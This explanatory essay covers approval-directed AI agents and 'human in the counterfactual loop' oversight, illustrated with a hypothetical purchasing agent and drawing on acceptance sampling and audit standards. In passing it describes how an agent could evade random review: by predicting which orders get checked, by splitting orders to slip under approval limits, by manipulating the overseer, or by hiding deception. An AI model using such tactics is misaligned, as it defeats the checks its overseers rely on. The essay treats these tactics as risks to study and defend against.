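# AI agents that act on predicted approval and only occasionally ask for it

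## What is an agent that acts on predicted approval and rarely asks?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that estimates how a particular person or group, its *principal*, would rate each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Approval* means the rating the principal gives an action, or would give it, after considering it for a stated length of time. The principal cannot rate every action before the agent takes it, so the agent relies on a learned model, the *approval predictor*, to estimate the ratings. The principal rates only a small random sample of decisions. An open question is whether so few real ratings can keep the predictions accurate, especially when the principal cannot tell a good action from a bad one.

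The design comes from Paul Christiano, who developed it in a series of essays starting in 2014. By 2016 it was also a small funded project. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a Future of Life Institute profile, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for "Counterfactual Human Oversight". Christiano was then a PhD student at Berkeley.

### Hugh and Arthur

In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, the principal is a human called Hugh (Christiano's word for the role is "overseer") and the agent is called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action after long consideration, then does whatever scores highest. In symbols, Arthur picks

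a* = argmax over a of E[r(a)]

where r(a) is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give action a, and E averages over everything Arthur is unsure of, including what Hugh would say.

How much work this takes depends on the programmer's tools. With a system that could answer questions in ordinary language, the programmer would need only a loop that asks one question about each action: if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think, how good would he call this action, from 0 to 1? The task is harder with a learner that has only labelled examples. Arthur then keeps a statistical model of past observations and ratings, and picks the action with the highest predicted rating at the present moment. Hugh can later rate any action for any past moment, including actions Arthur did not take. This version is the closest to present-day machine learning, but Christiano liked it least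 and did not want to use it where the stakes were high.

A goal-directed agent, by contrast, has a target outcome and takes whatever action its model predicts will bring that outcome about. In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves it predicts will win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good after studying the position at length. If Hugh would misjudge the position, Arthur's choice of move will reflect the same mistake.

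The Arbital essay argues that Hugh gets a milder kind of failure in return. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its principal would correct it. If Hugh is instead apathetic and rates everything superficially, Arthur becomes a sloppy worker, and somebody notices. Christiano allows one exception, when Hugh has approved of actions that conceal the mistake. Arthur might also pursue goals internally in order to make good predictions. Christiano proposed that Hugh's approval govern the internal steps too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. He thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone could realistically build such an agent, so the mildness of the failures is a conjecture about a design nobody had built. A separate dispute is whether Arthur would learn to exploit errors in the predictor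 or manipulate Hugh.

Christiano later used the name "act-based agents" for this design and two related ones. In Arbital's version of that essay, an approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer. All three aim at what the user wants in the short term, as means to the user's own ends. *Abstract approval-direction*, a more formal restatement also on Arbital, has the agent maximize the extent to which its operator would consider an action good "upon reflection", and notes that both "the operator" and "upon reflection" still need definitions. A definition of approval therefore has to state how long the operator reflects, because an agent that predicts ratings given after ten seconds may do badly on ratings given after a week.

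Christiano acknowledges that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of Arthur's and Hugh's judgment, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. Using Arthur still has advantages over Hugh doing the job himself, mostly because the Hugh whose approval counts is hypothetical. The real Hugh can be away while Arthur and many similar agents consult predictions of him. The hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision worth a few cents, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate much smaller steps, such as which line of a chess game to explore next, and billions of well-judged small steps might produce a system much smarter than he is. One approval-directed agent could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

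I think these replies do raise the limit that Hugh's judgment sets on the agent, if their assumptions hold. Each one assumes that more time and help would improve Hugh's judgment, and that a model can predict the improved judgment from the few examples of it that exist.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

The description so far doesn't specify how often the real Hugh has to rate anything. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, another Arbital essay, addresses this with a system that consults a person with very small probability and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have wanted.

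A made-up case will help with the numbers. A large company runs a purchasing agent that chooses suppliers, quantities and prices. It makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, and the company's purchasing manager, who is the principal, reviews 1 in 1,000 of them, which comes to 1,000 reviews. One decision then goes like this:

1. The agent has to order valves and has offers from four suppliers.
2. The program flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example it lands heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions, which would give the manager about ten reviews a year. At the company's sampling rate it lands heads 0.1% of the time.
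3. On heads, the program sends the manager the decision and its context, and the manager rates it. The rating may arrive long after the order has gone out. On tails, the manager hears nothing.
4. Either way, the approval predictor estimates the rating the manager would eventually give if the coin had landed heads, and the agent acts on that estimate.
5. Any real rating joins the data on which the predictor trains.

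In the fourth step, the agent does not wait for the manager's rating even on heads, so a late rating has no influence on the order it concerns. The rating is used to correct the predictor for later orders and to measure how far off the prediction was. As long as the agent cannot foresee the coin flip, the "counterfactual" prediction is an ordinary conditional prediction of what the manager will say if the coin lands heads. The coin also makes the reviewed orders a random sample of all orders, and any statistical guarantee would have to rely on that.

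### Other ways to keep a person involved

The name plays on older terms from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how involved a person is in each use of force. A weapon with a human *in* the loop fires only on a human command. One with a human *on* the loop can fire by itself, but an operator watches and may override it. One with a human *out of* the loop needs no human input. The terms are still used, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article about the US Department of Defense, defines them in nearly the same way. They compare as follows when applied to the purchasing agent.

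| Supervision | What the manager does | Orders the manager looks at | Can the manager stop a given order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each order | All 1,000,000 | Yes |
| On the loop | Watches, and overrides if necessary | As many as anyone can follow | Yes, if quick enough |
| Out of the loop | Nothing | None | No |
| In the counterfactual loop | Rates a random few, often afterwards | About 1,000 | Usually not |

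A person who must approve everything may not be judging much of it, so the top row may be less safe than it looks. Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer on an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operators have half a second to overrule the machine, and few care to. Office work has a slower version of the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. The company replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command, and testers refused about 17% of these early in a session but about 5% once they had seen fifty or more requests. The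 exact rates deserve some caution, because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the requests with an automated check and the testers were not working on their own code, but these reasons don't as easily explain why refusals fell with repetition.

People also drift from one row of the table to another without deciding to. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier study by the same company, in which experienced users moved from in the loop to on the loop by no longer approving each step and instead interrupting when something looked wrong. Some regulators never expected the top row to be the norm. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, notes that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

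*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates *control*, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from *oversight*, which mostly looks back to detect and repair them. By that distinction, the manager's late ratings are oversight, and only the predictor can stop a bad order. Human judgment shaped the predictor, but no human is present when an order needs to be stopped. A critic of autonomous weapons could fairly classify this counterfactual loop as "out of the loop". Human Rights Watch already puts weapons with a human on the loop in that category when the supervision is limited enough.

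In the Arbital essay, Christiano disagreed conditionally. He proposed recording the circumstances of past decisions and testing whether a machine or a human operator better predicts the verdict people reach after extended deliberation. If the machine does, he thought, a human in the counterfactual loop would be a legitimate response to the most common human-rights objections, though he worried more that such weapons would make killing easy. His test measures whether decisions match considered human judgment, while the 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires that a person give the command. A machine could therefore pass the test without meeting the definition.

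### Why predict, and why still ask

The argument for predicting approval is mostly about time. Suppose the purchasing manager has 1,000 hours a year for reviews. That allows 3.6 seconds per order if the manager reviews every order, but an hour each if the manager reviews only the sample, which is enough to read the contract and phone the supplier. As Christiano told Kumar, a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision that the machine made in one second. The agent doesn't have to wait for anyone, and one manager can oversee many agents. Slow review also allows for principals who could never approve each action as it happens, such as a whole democracy, which is Christiano's extreme example.

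Prediction also has an advantage over fixed rules. The Arbital essay considers a rule that buys any asset whose price should be higher tomorrow. The asset might be frozen, or the purchase might cause legal or political trouble that the rule's author never thought of. A predictor that has learned enough about what the principal objects to can detect such problems without anyone listing them beforehand.

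The agent still asks occasionally, partly to keep the principal in practice, since a person who almost never steps in will forget how to do the job. Christiano considers this a weak requirement, because a few careful reviews a day or a month, spread over thousands of machines, would meet it. The more important reason is to collect training data. A capable system can infer a lot from little. If it has heard someone ask for care with some boxes, it can expect an objection to any plan that involves dropping them. A weak system may have to ask regularly to learn its principal's judgment, though many similar agents can share the answers so that each asks less often.

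An agent might also ask outside of random checks. Christiano wanted Hugh to make Arthur consult him before high-stakes actions, sometimes even when Arthur's prediction is right, so that Arthur will still ask when he is wrongly confident. By 2016 Christiano was describing to Kumar a scheme in which evaluators look at the decisions whose ratings would most reduce uncertainty, such as a phone interrupting a call with a calendar alert for the first time. Such checks may improve the predictor more per hour of review, but they are a poor measure of the agent's typical performance because the decisions are chosen for being unusual.

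The Arbital essay observes that when the predictor is strong, every failure happens either because it mispredicted the principal or because the principal would have made the same mistake. More reviews help with mispredictions, but not with a bad order that the manager would still have approved after considering it for a full hour.

### Why ratings must reflect the stakes

Even a principal who knows the right answer can give ratings that lead the agent astray. In the bridge example from Arbital's essay on Hugh and Arthur, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge, and puts the chance of a collapse at 1%. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action a rating of 0. Then the expected ratings are

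- cross: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- stay: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and Arthur crosses. He has predicted Hugh's ratings perfectly well. The fault is in the ratings, which record which action was best and leave out how much worse the other one was.

Christiano offers two remedies and suggests using both. Hugh can rate the choice by the information Arthur had, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Or Hugh can rate the consequences, with a very bad rating for a crossing that ends in the river and only a small penalty for excessive caution. To see how small the penalty must be, suppose a safe crossing scores 1, a collapse scores 0, and staying put scores w whether or not the bridge would hold. If the chance of collapse is 1%, Arthur stays when w is greater than 0.99. With a rating of 0.95 for caution, he would still cross. At 0.999 he stays, but he would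 also refuse any other bridge with more than a 0.1% chance of collapse.

The purchasing manager will often meet this problem, because late reviews are made with hindsight. Suppose one supplier is slightly cheaper but has a 1% chance of sending faulty valves that halt the factory. By the time of the review, the manager knows whether the valves worked. If the rating rewards whichever choice turned out better, the cheaper supplier has a predicted approval of 0.99. Over 10,000 such orders, the agent would pick that supplier every time and halt the factory about 100 times. To apply the first remedy, the manager needs a record of what the agent knew when it placed the order and how likely it thought a fault was then. The second remedy requires a rating scale fine enough to weigh a small saving against a halted factory.

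## What does checking a random sample of decisions guarantee?

If the purchasing manager reviews 1,000 orders out of 1,000,000, nobody looks at the other 999,000. Christiano explained why he trusts them anyway in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He treats the random ratings as training data for an agent that is already at work, and his argument depends on how the program picks the orders to review.

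### The argument from an unpredictable coin

Applied to the purchasing agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any order may turn out to be one that the manager reviews.
2. The program picks orders for review after the agent has decided on them.
3. The agent cannot predict which orders the program will pick.
4. The reviewed orders therefore cannot differ from the rest in any way that the agent could have noticed when it decided.
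5. An agent that behaves well on the reviewed orders therefore behaves well on the rest.

In the loop described earlier, the program flips its coin before the agent decides. That works too, as long as the agent can't see the result, but flipping the coin afterwards is safer because there is no result to leak while the agent is deciding.

The conclusion is a statement about probabilities. Let r be the rating the manager would give an order, and let C be 1 if the coin selects that order and 0 otherwise. The coin is independent of the order and of what the agent did with it, so

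E[r | C = 1] = E[r]

and the selected orders have the same expected rating as all orders. Suppose the agent overpays a favoured supplier on 2% of its orders. It has no way to keep those orders out of the reviews, so about 20 of the 1,000 reviewed orders will be overpayments too, give or take some sampling error. The agent can reliably improve the reviewed orders only by improving all of them.

The guarantee fails if the agent can predict which orders will be reviewed. Suppose the program draws its random numbers in a predictable way, and the agent learns to recognise a set of 10,000 orders that includes all 1,000 reviewed ones. It could then handle those 10,000 perfectly and do anything with the remaining 990,000, and the manager would see nothing wrong. Christiano wrote that he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this. That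 seems right for a learner that only sees purchase orders, but it is less clear for an agent that can read code and run programs on the company's computers.

Christiano expected the scheme to be overkill for most applications. He valued it because it showed that a solution exists that is almost perfectly robust and needs fairly few resources. This suggests that people who scale up ordinary training will find something that works, whether or not it is this method.

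### Fixed training sets and separate tests

Engineers more commonly collect and label data, train a system on it, and then deploy the system. Christiano's essay lists two familiar ways this can go wrong. Conditions change over time, so the data becomes less relevant, and the data may contain coincidences that don't hold elsewhere.

Suppose the purchasing agent's approval predictor was trained on last year's orders, when every supplier with slow delivery also charged too much. The predictor may have learned to mark down slow delivery and ignore price. It would score well on orders held back from the same year, because they contain the same coincidence. This year a slow but cheap supplier enters the market, and the agent keeps rejecting it. Under random checks, some of those rejections reach the manager, who can rate both the rejected offer and the accepted one, and the predictor is updated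 with those ratings. Random checks add new kinds of order to the training data roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

Engineers already guard against drift by continuing to gather data after deployment. Christiano presents random checking as the limiting case of that practice, in which the training data is a random subset of the real decisions and training never stops. He had worried that training with human ratings could only give helpful information to a sophisticated AI system, and could not be part of the definition of correct behaviour. Thinking about random checks largely removed the narrow versions of that worry, though he considered many related issues still open.

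A separate suite of test orders doesn't support the same inference, because someone has to write the orders and the agent may be able to tell them from real ones. Recent models do sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If the agent can tell, good behaviour on the suite implies little about its behaviour elsewhere. The agent can't recognise a randomly checked order as a test, because the order is real whether or not anyone reviews it.

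Even when the test data closely resembles real use, a good score shows only how well a system performs on average. DeepMind (2019) made this point about the standard practice of training on one data set and testing on another, which leaves worst-case performance unknown. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on preventing unacceptable behaviour, adds that including acceptability in the training objective gives an average-case guarantee that holds only while deployment resembles training. Random checks with continued updating deal with drift away from the training conditions, but they still guarantee only average performance.

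### What exactly is guaranteed?

Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for a learning algorithm. Both compare the learner with the best fixed predictor in some class, such as all the strategies a human could carry out. A *batch* guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano thought this kind was more or less impossible to use rigorously in practice, because real conditions rarely match the training data. An *online* guarantee covers any sequence of cases. It requires the learner's total score to be close to the best fixed predictor's, and the gap between the two is called *regret*.

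If the coin is unpredictable and the predictor keeps updating, the average rating that the manager would give the purchasing agent's orders over a long period is guaranteed to come close to the best average that any predictor in the class would have earned. If the updating stops, the reviews still measure how well the agent is doing, but nothing corrects its behaviour when conditions change.

How close the agent comes to the best fixed predictor depends on the number of ratings. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) analyses a learner that follows the advice of K competing predictors and sees the true outcome in at most n rounds, a problem that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues studied in 2005. When outcomes vary as much as possible, the paper's limit on regret per decision is of the order of √(log K / n). With 1,000 predictors and 1,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to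 1, that is roughly 0.08, leaving constants aside. With the ten ratings a year that Christiano's coin example would produce, it is 0.8, nearly the whole scale. The limit does not depend on the total number of orders, so 1,000 ratings are as good for ten million orders as for one million. But in a changing market, even the best fixed predictor may be poor unless the K predictors include some that learn from new data.

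Actual learners can do much better than such worst-case limits. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports simulations with 225 predictors and 50,000 rounds, in which a learner that looked up only some of the outcomes had slightly more regret than one that saw them all. This is encouraging for learning from few ratings, but that learner adjusted its chance of asking as it went along, whereas the manager's coin has the same bias for every order.

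An agent can also have a good average while failing on every decision that matters. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano imagines a predictor that is at human level overall and far better than humans at some trivial detail. It gains a point each time it gets the detail right and uses one up each time it makes a completely wrong prediction about something important. Suppose a human buyer at the purchasing company would average 0.90. An agent that scores 0.91 on 999,000 routine orders and 0 on 1,000 major contracts averages about 0.909, so it beats the human buyer despite failing on every major contract.

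Christiano thought this behaviour very unnatural and proposed a stricter comparison to exclude it. The agent would also have to do as well as simple modifications of itself, such as a person who follows the agent on routine orders and uses ordinary judgment on major ones. He called this approach "unsatisfying", and it is hard to say which modifications count as simple. Ratings that reflect the stakes also help, because one ruined contract then lowers the average far more than an overpriced box of valves does. But if the coin selects 1 order in 1,000, the manager can expect to see only one of the year's 1,000 contracts.

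### When averages are enough

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when a guarantee about average performance is enough. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care mainly about how the system behaves over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may behave badly for a while after conditions change, but retraining corrects it before the total damage becomes serious.

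The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, let k be the delay before the system has trained on a decision, counted in further decisions, and let T be the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that does what its principal wants throughout, to be at most of the order of

ρk√T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the loss per decision shrinks as T grows. With four times as many orders, the limit on the total loss doubles, so the limit per order halves.

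The company can't lose more than ρT in any case, so, again leaving constants aside, this formula is informative only if the delay k is smaller than √T. For one year's 1,000,000 orders, that means a delay of under 1,000 orders, or about nine hours. If the manager's ratings take a month to arrive, the agent places some 83,000 orders in the meantime, and the formula gives a limit below ρT only after almost seven billion orders. While a rating is pending, the agent can repeat the same mistake on every similar order. The formula also assumes feedback on every decision, which rare reviews don't supply. However, it is a worst-case limit, and a real learner may recover much sooner.

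The standard proof also doesn't cover neural networks. It assumes convex losses, for which any local optimum is also the best overall, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano argued, plausibly, that a similar limit should hold for them anyway, because whatever stops training from finding the best model also holds back the badly behaved model that one would compare it with. He added that all the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

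Speed also matters if the agent might become deceptive. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that restates Christiano's argument, warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly, and possibly malignly, while it is still adjusting. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, similarly argues that occasional inspections of a model have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a model that is already deceptive may start to hide the evidence. A deceptive agent still can't predict the coin, but it could make its orders look better to the manager than they are.

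Low stakes don't protect against a principal who rates decisions wrongly. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over thousands of days. He thought AI could still cause enormous trouble in that world if people couldn't understand the steps.

Designers can sometimes lower the stakes on purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company might argue that its research agent is safe. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Training first brings the share of mistakes below some limit, and further training during use keeps it there. The company must also show that this share of mistakes cannot lead to an unacceptable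 outcome.

That last step is hard because a limit on the share of mistakes doesn't limit which decisions go wrong. If the purchasing agent errs on at most 0.1% of orders, the company must still be able to survive the worst 1,000 orders the agent could place in a year, even if the agent coordinates them. The regular resets in the research example limit how many harmful actions the agent can coordinate. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet, and their sketch assumes the system is not extremely superhuman.

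### When one decision can be irreversible

Random checks offer little protection in a *high-stakes* setting, where a single act can do irreparable damage. At the company's sampling rate, 999 in 1,000 such acts would go unreviewed, and the review of the remaining one would probably come too late.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a system that works well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing all the humans. An agent making a million decisions a year would make that decision about once in a billion years. Among a billion such agents, it would happen about once a year, even though their average behaviour would be excellent.

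Christiano had proposed a framework for such cases in 2016, called "learning with catastrophes". A catastrophe is an event so bad that people won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, a judge can say whether any transcript is catastrophic, even if it describes a situation that never happened. During real use, there is no time to ask the judge. The framework measures the agent's success by the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and the reward it earns if it doesn't.

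The obvious method is to search for catastrophes before each real episode by running the agent in every possible simulated environment. If any run ends in catastrophe, the program adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and restarts the search. The real episode can begin once a full search finds no catastrophe. Christiano argued that a competent learner would eventually pass, but the search takes exponentially long.

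The method also requires a policy that avoids catastrophe whatever happens. No such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environments end in disaster no matter what the agent does. The judge must therefore decide whether the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it could reasonably have faced.

*Adversarial training* is the practical substitute for the exhaustive search. A second learner, the adversary, is rewarded for inventing situations in which the agent fails, and the agent then trains on those failures. For the purchasing agent, the adversary might invent a supplier whose paperwork is perfect but whose part would wreck the production line. The program records what the agent would have ordered without placing the order.

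An adversary can still miss failures. Christiano gave an example in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The first twenty would take about 24 days in total, and the twenty-first would take another 24. The real world is far more varied than any training procedure and will eventually produce failures that the adversary never reached. In the AXRP interview, Christiano suggested making the search easier by letting the adversary alter the agent's internal signals without having to find an input that produces them. But then it is unclear what situation the agent is responding to, which makes it hard to tell whether its action is a failure, because almost any action is right in some situation.

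Adversarial training also loses the advantage of using a coin flip to choose which real orders to check. The invented orders are again a separate test suite, so good behaviour on them supports a conclusion about real orders only if they resemble real orders closely enough.

The early evidence was mixed at best. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried the approach on a small problem. A language model proposed continuations of a story, a classifier had to filter out any in which somebody got hurt, and people used a software tool to help them search for failures. The injuries were fictional, so failures in the test were harmless. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) pointed out that even systems with superhuman skill in a narrow domain, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, were highly vulnerable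 to adversarial attack. Worst-case reliability might therefore continue to lag behind average ability as systems improve.

For acts that could do serious harm, the alternative is to make the agent consult its principal first, as Christiano wanted. The purchasing company could have the program hold any order above $100,000 until the manager has rated it, so that the manager can prevent the harm. But if the program holds too many orders, the manager may begin to approve them by reflex, as many of Anthropic's testers did with permission requests.

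Someone also has to specify in advance which orders are grave. A price limit is easy to write down, but it could miss a $40 valve that may halt the factory. If the predictor sorts the orders, any grave order it misclassifies as routine goes out without review. Random checks of the orders classified as routine would show the manager roughly how often this happens, but only after the orders have gone out.

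## What do auditors and factory inspectors know about checking only a sample?

Factory inspectors and financial auditors have had the purchasing manager's problem for about a century: they must judge a large number of items after examining only a few. Their arithmetic applies to the agent's orders almost unchanged, and auditors also have rules for what to do when they cannot tell whether an item is sound.

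### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed *acceptance sampling* at Bell Telephone Laboratories, starting in the 1920s, for a telephone system that needed huge numbers of components. The Second World War spread the method. CQE Academy's training text *Acceptance Sampling* explains that some tests destroyed the munitions being checked, so nobody could have tested them all. The US military issued its sampling tables as MIL-STD-105 in 1950. *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, a textbook chapter, groups the last version, 105E, with its civilian counterparts, ANSI/ASQC Z1.4 and ISO 2859.

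A *lot* is a batch of items that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a plan needs only the lot size, the sample size n, and the acceptance number c, which is the most faulty items the sample can contain for the lot to pass. The *producer's risk* is the chance that a good lot fails, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance that a bad lot passes. The buyer and seller have to agree on what "good" and "bad" mean.

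In an example from Minitab's *All statistics and graphs for Attributes Acceptance Sampling*, a page of software documentation, a good lot has 1.5% faulty items and a bad one has 10%. The producer's risk may be at most 5% and the consumer's risk at most 10%. For a large lot, the smallest single sample that meets both limits is 52 items, with up to two faults allowed. If a fraction p of the lot is faulty, the chance that it passes is

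(1 − p)^52 + 52p(1 − p)^51 + 1326p²(1 − p)^50

where the three terms are the chances of finding no faults, one fault and two faults. Plotted against p, this is the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. Some points on it are:

| Faulty items in the lot | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 1.5% | 95.7% |
| 3% | 79.5% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 1.1% |

The plan separates good lots from bad ones fairly well, but a lot with 5% faults has about an even chance of passing. A buyer who allowed no faults in the 52 items would reject more than half of the lots that both sides had agreed to call good.

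Dodge and Romig often combined sampling with *rectifying inspection*, in which inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the faulty ones. With the 52-item plan, this keeps the average fault rate after inspection below about 2.6%, however bad the supplier is, because the worst lots nearly always fail and have their faulty items replaced. The purchasing company can't count on this protection, since most orders have already gone out by the time of the review. To get it, the company would have to hold each batch of orders until the sample from it had passed.

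The military and ISO standards also adjust inspection to the supplier's record. Inspectors switch from normal to *tightened* inspection, usually by lowering the acceptance number, when two lots fail within any five in a row. They return to normal after five lots in a row pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, they stop accepting the supplier's goods until the supplier has fixed the problem. A long run of good lots permits *reduced* inspection, with smaller samples. By the same logic, a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000 might suit a purchasing agent with a long clean record, but the company should raise the rate after a bad failure and probably also after any large update to the approval predictor.

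### What a clean record shows

Suppose the manager reviews 1,000 orders and finds nothing wrong. If a fraction p of all orders is bad, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the manager can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the orders are bad. The shortcut is called the *rule of three*: after n checks with no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.)

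With this clean record, as many as 3,000 of 1,000,000 orders (0.3%) could plausibly be failures, though the real number may well be zero. To lower that limit to 300, the manager would need 10,000 clean reviews. A single failure among the original 1,000 reviews would raise the limit to about 4,700.

For an overpriced box of valves, 3,000 bad orders a year may be tolerable. Now suppose that ten of the million orders are disastrous. The chance that the coin selects at least one of them is

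1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

and to raise that chance to 95% the manager would have to review about 26% of all orders, or 259,000. A manager with 1,000 hours a year would have 14 seconds for each. Plain random sampling is a good way to measure common failures, but it hardly ever finds ones this rare.

### How auditors choose what to examine

Audits of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those audits. Most other American audits follow AU-C 530, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and many other countries use ISA 530 or a national version of it. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) publishes one such version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), which conforms to the international text. The standards differ little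 on the points that matter here.

Auditors use samples to test whether a company's controls work, such as whether someone approved each payment. In PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate tests 60 items and finds no failures, which is acceptable. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3/60 is 5%. Two failures in the 60 would be too many. These samples can be small because the tolerable failure rate is fairly high. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which applies AU-C 530 to US federal agencies, sets a minimum of 45 items for a control sample. Finding no failures in 45 items gives 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

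Auditors also use samples to estimate errors in money. Before sampling, the auditor sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error an account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. The auditor then scales up the error found in the sample to estimate the error in the whole account. If a sample of 50 items out of 1,000 contains $3,000 in overstatements, an auditor using the PCAOB's method projects $60,000 for the account. The projection has to be well below the tolerable amount, because the true error could be larger than the sample suggests.

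Auditors often know which items are likely to contain errors and may choose to test those, such as unusual transactions or balances owed by a customer in financial trouble. This can find more errors per hour than a random sample, but GAO warns that it is incorrect to project the results to items nobody tested. Likewise, if the manager reviews the orders whose ratings would most improve the predictor, the results can't be projected to the orders nobody reviewed.

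In practice, auditors combine the methods. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (AICPA, 2017) gives the example of a company that records $2 million of new fixed assets, with five items accounting for $1.6 million and 400 small ones for the rest. The auditor examines all five large items, then decides whether the remaining $400,000 needs a sample at all. PCAOB similarly requires auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk. In August, IAASB (2026), the international standard-setter for audits, published proposals that would embed the risk-based approach further. They would revise the standards on risk response, evidence and analytical procedures, but not ISA 530, the standard on sampling.

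Auditors must also sample from the right list. An auditor who checks recorded sales will never find a sale that somebody failed to record. To find one, the auditor has to start from something like the shipping documents. Similarly, if the purchasing manager samples only from orders the agent placed, the manager can't find a part that the agent should have ordered but didn't. To find such omissions, the manager would have to sample from the requests the factory sent to the agent.

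### Weighting the sample by stakes

*Monetary unit sampling* gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so an order's chance of review is proportional to its price. Suppose the purchasing company spends roughly $2 billion on 1,000 major contracts at $1 million each and 999,000 routine orders, nearly all at about $1,000. To get about 1,000 reviews, the program now selects each order independently, with a probability equal to its price divided by $2 million. A contract has a 50% chance of review, and a $1,000 order has a 1 in 2,000 chance.

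| | Every order equally likely | Every dollar equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts reviewed | About 1 | About 500 |
| Routine orders reviewed | About 999 | About 500 |
| Upper limit on bad routine orders if none is found | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |
| Chance of reviewing any of ten disastrous contracts | 1% | 99.9% |
| Chance of reviewing any of ten disastrous $40 orders | 1% | 0.02% |

If the disasters are among the contracts, weighting the sample by price raises the chance of finding them from near zero to near certainty with the same number of reviews. The weighted sample does put a looser limit on routine failures. Price is also only a proxy for stakes, so the weighted sample is fifty times less likely than a plain one to include the $40 valve that can halt the factory.

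The company could weight its sampling by the predictor's estimate of harm instead of by price, but then an order whose danger the predictor missed would be unlikely to be reviewed. A minimum sampling rate for every order would reduce this problem. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000, there would again be a 1% chance that any of the ten valve orders is reviewed, which is still poor.

With weighting, a reviewed contract stands for two contracts and a reviewed $1,000 order stands for 2,000 orders, so the manager has to count each result that many times when averaging. The agent can also see the price, so it can tell that a contract is much more likely to be reviewed. The argument from the unpredictable coin then holds only among orders with the same chance of review, so good results on contracts don't show that the agent takes the same care over cheap orders. XRB likewise lets auditors project results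 from one group of items only to that group.

Price weighting is harder to evade by splitting an order than a fixed price limit is. An agent that must ask before spending more than $100,000 could avoid asking by dividing a $1 million contract into 1,000 orders of $1,000 each. Under price weighting, those orders together would still produce half a review on average, the same as the undivided contract. But the manager might see only one innocent-looking order and miss the pattern.

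### When the examiner misses what is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the manager recognises a bad order when they see it. Auditors use the term *nonsampling risk* for the possibility that this assumption is wrong. The PCAOB notes that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, either because the procedure is unsuitable or because the auditor reads a document containing the error and doesn't notice it.

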